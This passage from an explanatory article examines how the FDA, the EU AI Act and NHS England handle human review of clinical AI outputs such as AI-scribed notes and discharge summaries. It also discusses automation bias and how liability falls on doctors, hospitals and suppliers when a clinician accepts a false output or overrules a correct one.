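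If software meets all four criteria, its developer can sell it without FDA clearance, so the possibility of a doctor's review takes the place of a regulator's. Functions that can qualify include patient summaries such as discharge papers. If doctors miss half of the errors in those summaries, no earlier FDA review will have reduced the number of errors they had to catch.

The FDA does take automation bias into account by excluding software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. For instance, software that predicts the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours remains a device. But according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has not settled which decisions count as time-critical.

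A discharge summary isn't urgent in this sense, but a doctor with six minutes to check one may be as short of time as a doctor in an emergency. The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, not on how much time the hospital gives the doctor to check the summary.

According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the independent-review criterion. Such a test would be much more informative if it included false recommendations and measured how often clinicians rejected them in the time they normally have.

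### What will the EU AI Act require?

The EU puts more of the duty on developers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the AI Act's rule on human oversight as amended in July 2026. Under the rule, developers must design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also provide each system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

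The results from the trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the causes of this bias don't match how the Act divides responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their systems. For example, a developer can add a warning about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees in a day.

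Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. It has no equivalent rule for medicine.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 14 doesn't cover chatbots or scribes that aren't high-risk.

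The same regulation softened a duty that applies to AI systems in general. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The rules for devices may change again. Another law firm's analysis, Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), describes a pending proposal to make EU device law the main framework for medical AI.

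### What does NHS England expect of doctors who use AI scribes?

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes users "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record. They must check the AI scribe's notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any inaccuracies before adding the notes to the record. If the scribe translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the notes.

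Employers also have a duty to review the tool's accuracy and to use policies, training and, where needed, audits to make sure that staff check its output. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells employers to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. They still need to do this work when a supplier is on NHS England's list, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England carries out only preliminary completion checks.

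The advice could make errors harder to prove because it allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it also removes the best evidence of what the doctor and patient said. If a patient complains six months later that the doctor told them to stop tacrolimus, the signed note, which reads "Continue tacrolimus", may be the only record left. A hospital could keep recordings of a random sample of consultations, which would allow audits without storing every recording.

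### Who may be liable when a doctor accepts a false output?

Suppose the doctor signs the tacrolimus note, a colleague renews the prescription, and the patient suffers kidney damage. A medical board could discipline the doctor who signed. The patient could seek compensation from that doctor, the colleague, the hospital or the scribe's supplier. The hospital might then try to recover its costs from the supplier under their contract.

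A patient who sues a doctor for negligence over a false note generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below an accepted standard and that this caused the harm. This doctor had decided to stop the drug and could easily have read one line about it, so the claim looks fairly strong. It would be weaker if the error had been leaving something out of a summary of hundreds of pages. If most careful doctors would have missed that too, the patient might have to show that the hospital or supplier was at fault.

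According to NHS England's guidance, NHS organisations may still be liable for claims arising from AI products, particularly where they owe the patient a duty of care that they can't delegate. *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the UK law firm Ashfords, adds that even if a supplier is liable, it may not carry full responsibility.

The law firm Ashfords has found little case law on AI scribes so far, and NHS England, quoted in the medical news outlet Pulse, has called liability for AI products "complex and largely uncharted". A hospital therefore can't be sure that a contract or a signed note will protect it.

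### Who may be liable when a doctor rejects a correct output?

A doctor can also harm a patient by overruling an AI system that was right. The FSMB expects doctors who overrule an AI system to be able to defend the decision, generally on the grounds that following the recommendation would not have met the standard of care.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a mock-jury experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged two fictional lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the cases, one that didn't mention AI and four that gave different information about it.

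Participants were more likely to consider a radiologist who missed an abnormality legally culpable if the AI system had found it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. The podcast Code & Cure reports that if the AI system had missed it too, this did little to reduce the radiologist's blame.

Telling participants the AI system's error rates softened their judgement of radiologists who had disagreed with it. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI system flags 18 of those along with 98 of the 980 clear scans. Only 18 of its 116 flags (16%) are correct. A juror who hears only that the AI system flagged a scan may take this as near proof of a bleed, even though a radiologist who dismissed a flag would usually have been right.

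The way a doctor works with the AI system may also affect blame. In a later experiment, participants judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports 282 participants. They sided with the patient less often after an AI-assisted double read of the scan than after a single read, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

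Both experiments used fictional cases about scans, and real juries may judge a false sentence in a note differently. Still, a doctor who expects more blame for overruling a correct AI system may be tempted to accept doubtful outputs, which would weaken the review that the rules depend on.

### Should the doctor alone be responsible?

There are good reasons to hold the treating doctor responsible. The doctor knows the patient, can examine and question them, and may be the only professional who heard the consultation. The software's developer can't tell, for example, that a particular patient has just stopped taking tacrolimus. If doctors could blame the software for errors in anything they signed, they would have less reason to read documents before signing them, and patients might struggle to hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

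Doctors control only part of the risk. The developer has the most influence over how many of the AI system's outputs are false. The hospital influences how many outputs doctors check, and how well, through the time, sources and training it provides.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 notes contain a serious error and doctors catch half, leaving 30. To reduce this to 15 through review alone, doctors would have to catch 75%, more than unaided clinicians caught in any of the planted-error experiments. The developer could also reduce it to 15 by halving the errors in the drafts, as long as doctors still caught half.

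FSMB accepts part of this argument. It wants hospitals to train doctors, show them performance reports and regularly review how well the tools work, and it wants developers to build tools that boards can audit. But state boards regulate only doctors, so they can't hold a hospital or software company to these requests. Enforcing them would take other regulators, courts or contracts.

It seems fairest for each party to answer for the errors it could reasonably have prevented. A doctor who has time to read the medication lines but signs "Continue tacrolimus" without reading them should answer for the error. If the hospital gives the same doctor two minutes to check a summary of a 500-page record, and the summary leaves out an allergy, the hospital should bear most of the responsibility. If the supplier knew that its tool dropped allergies and told nobody, it should bear much of the responsibility.
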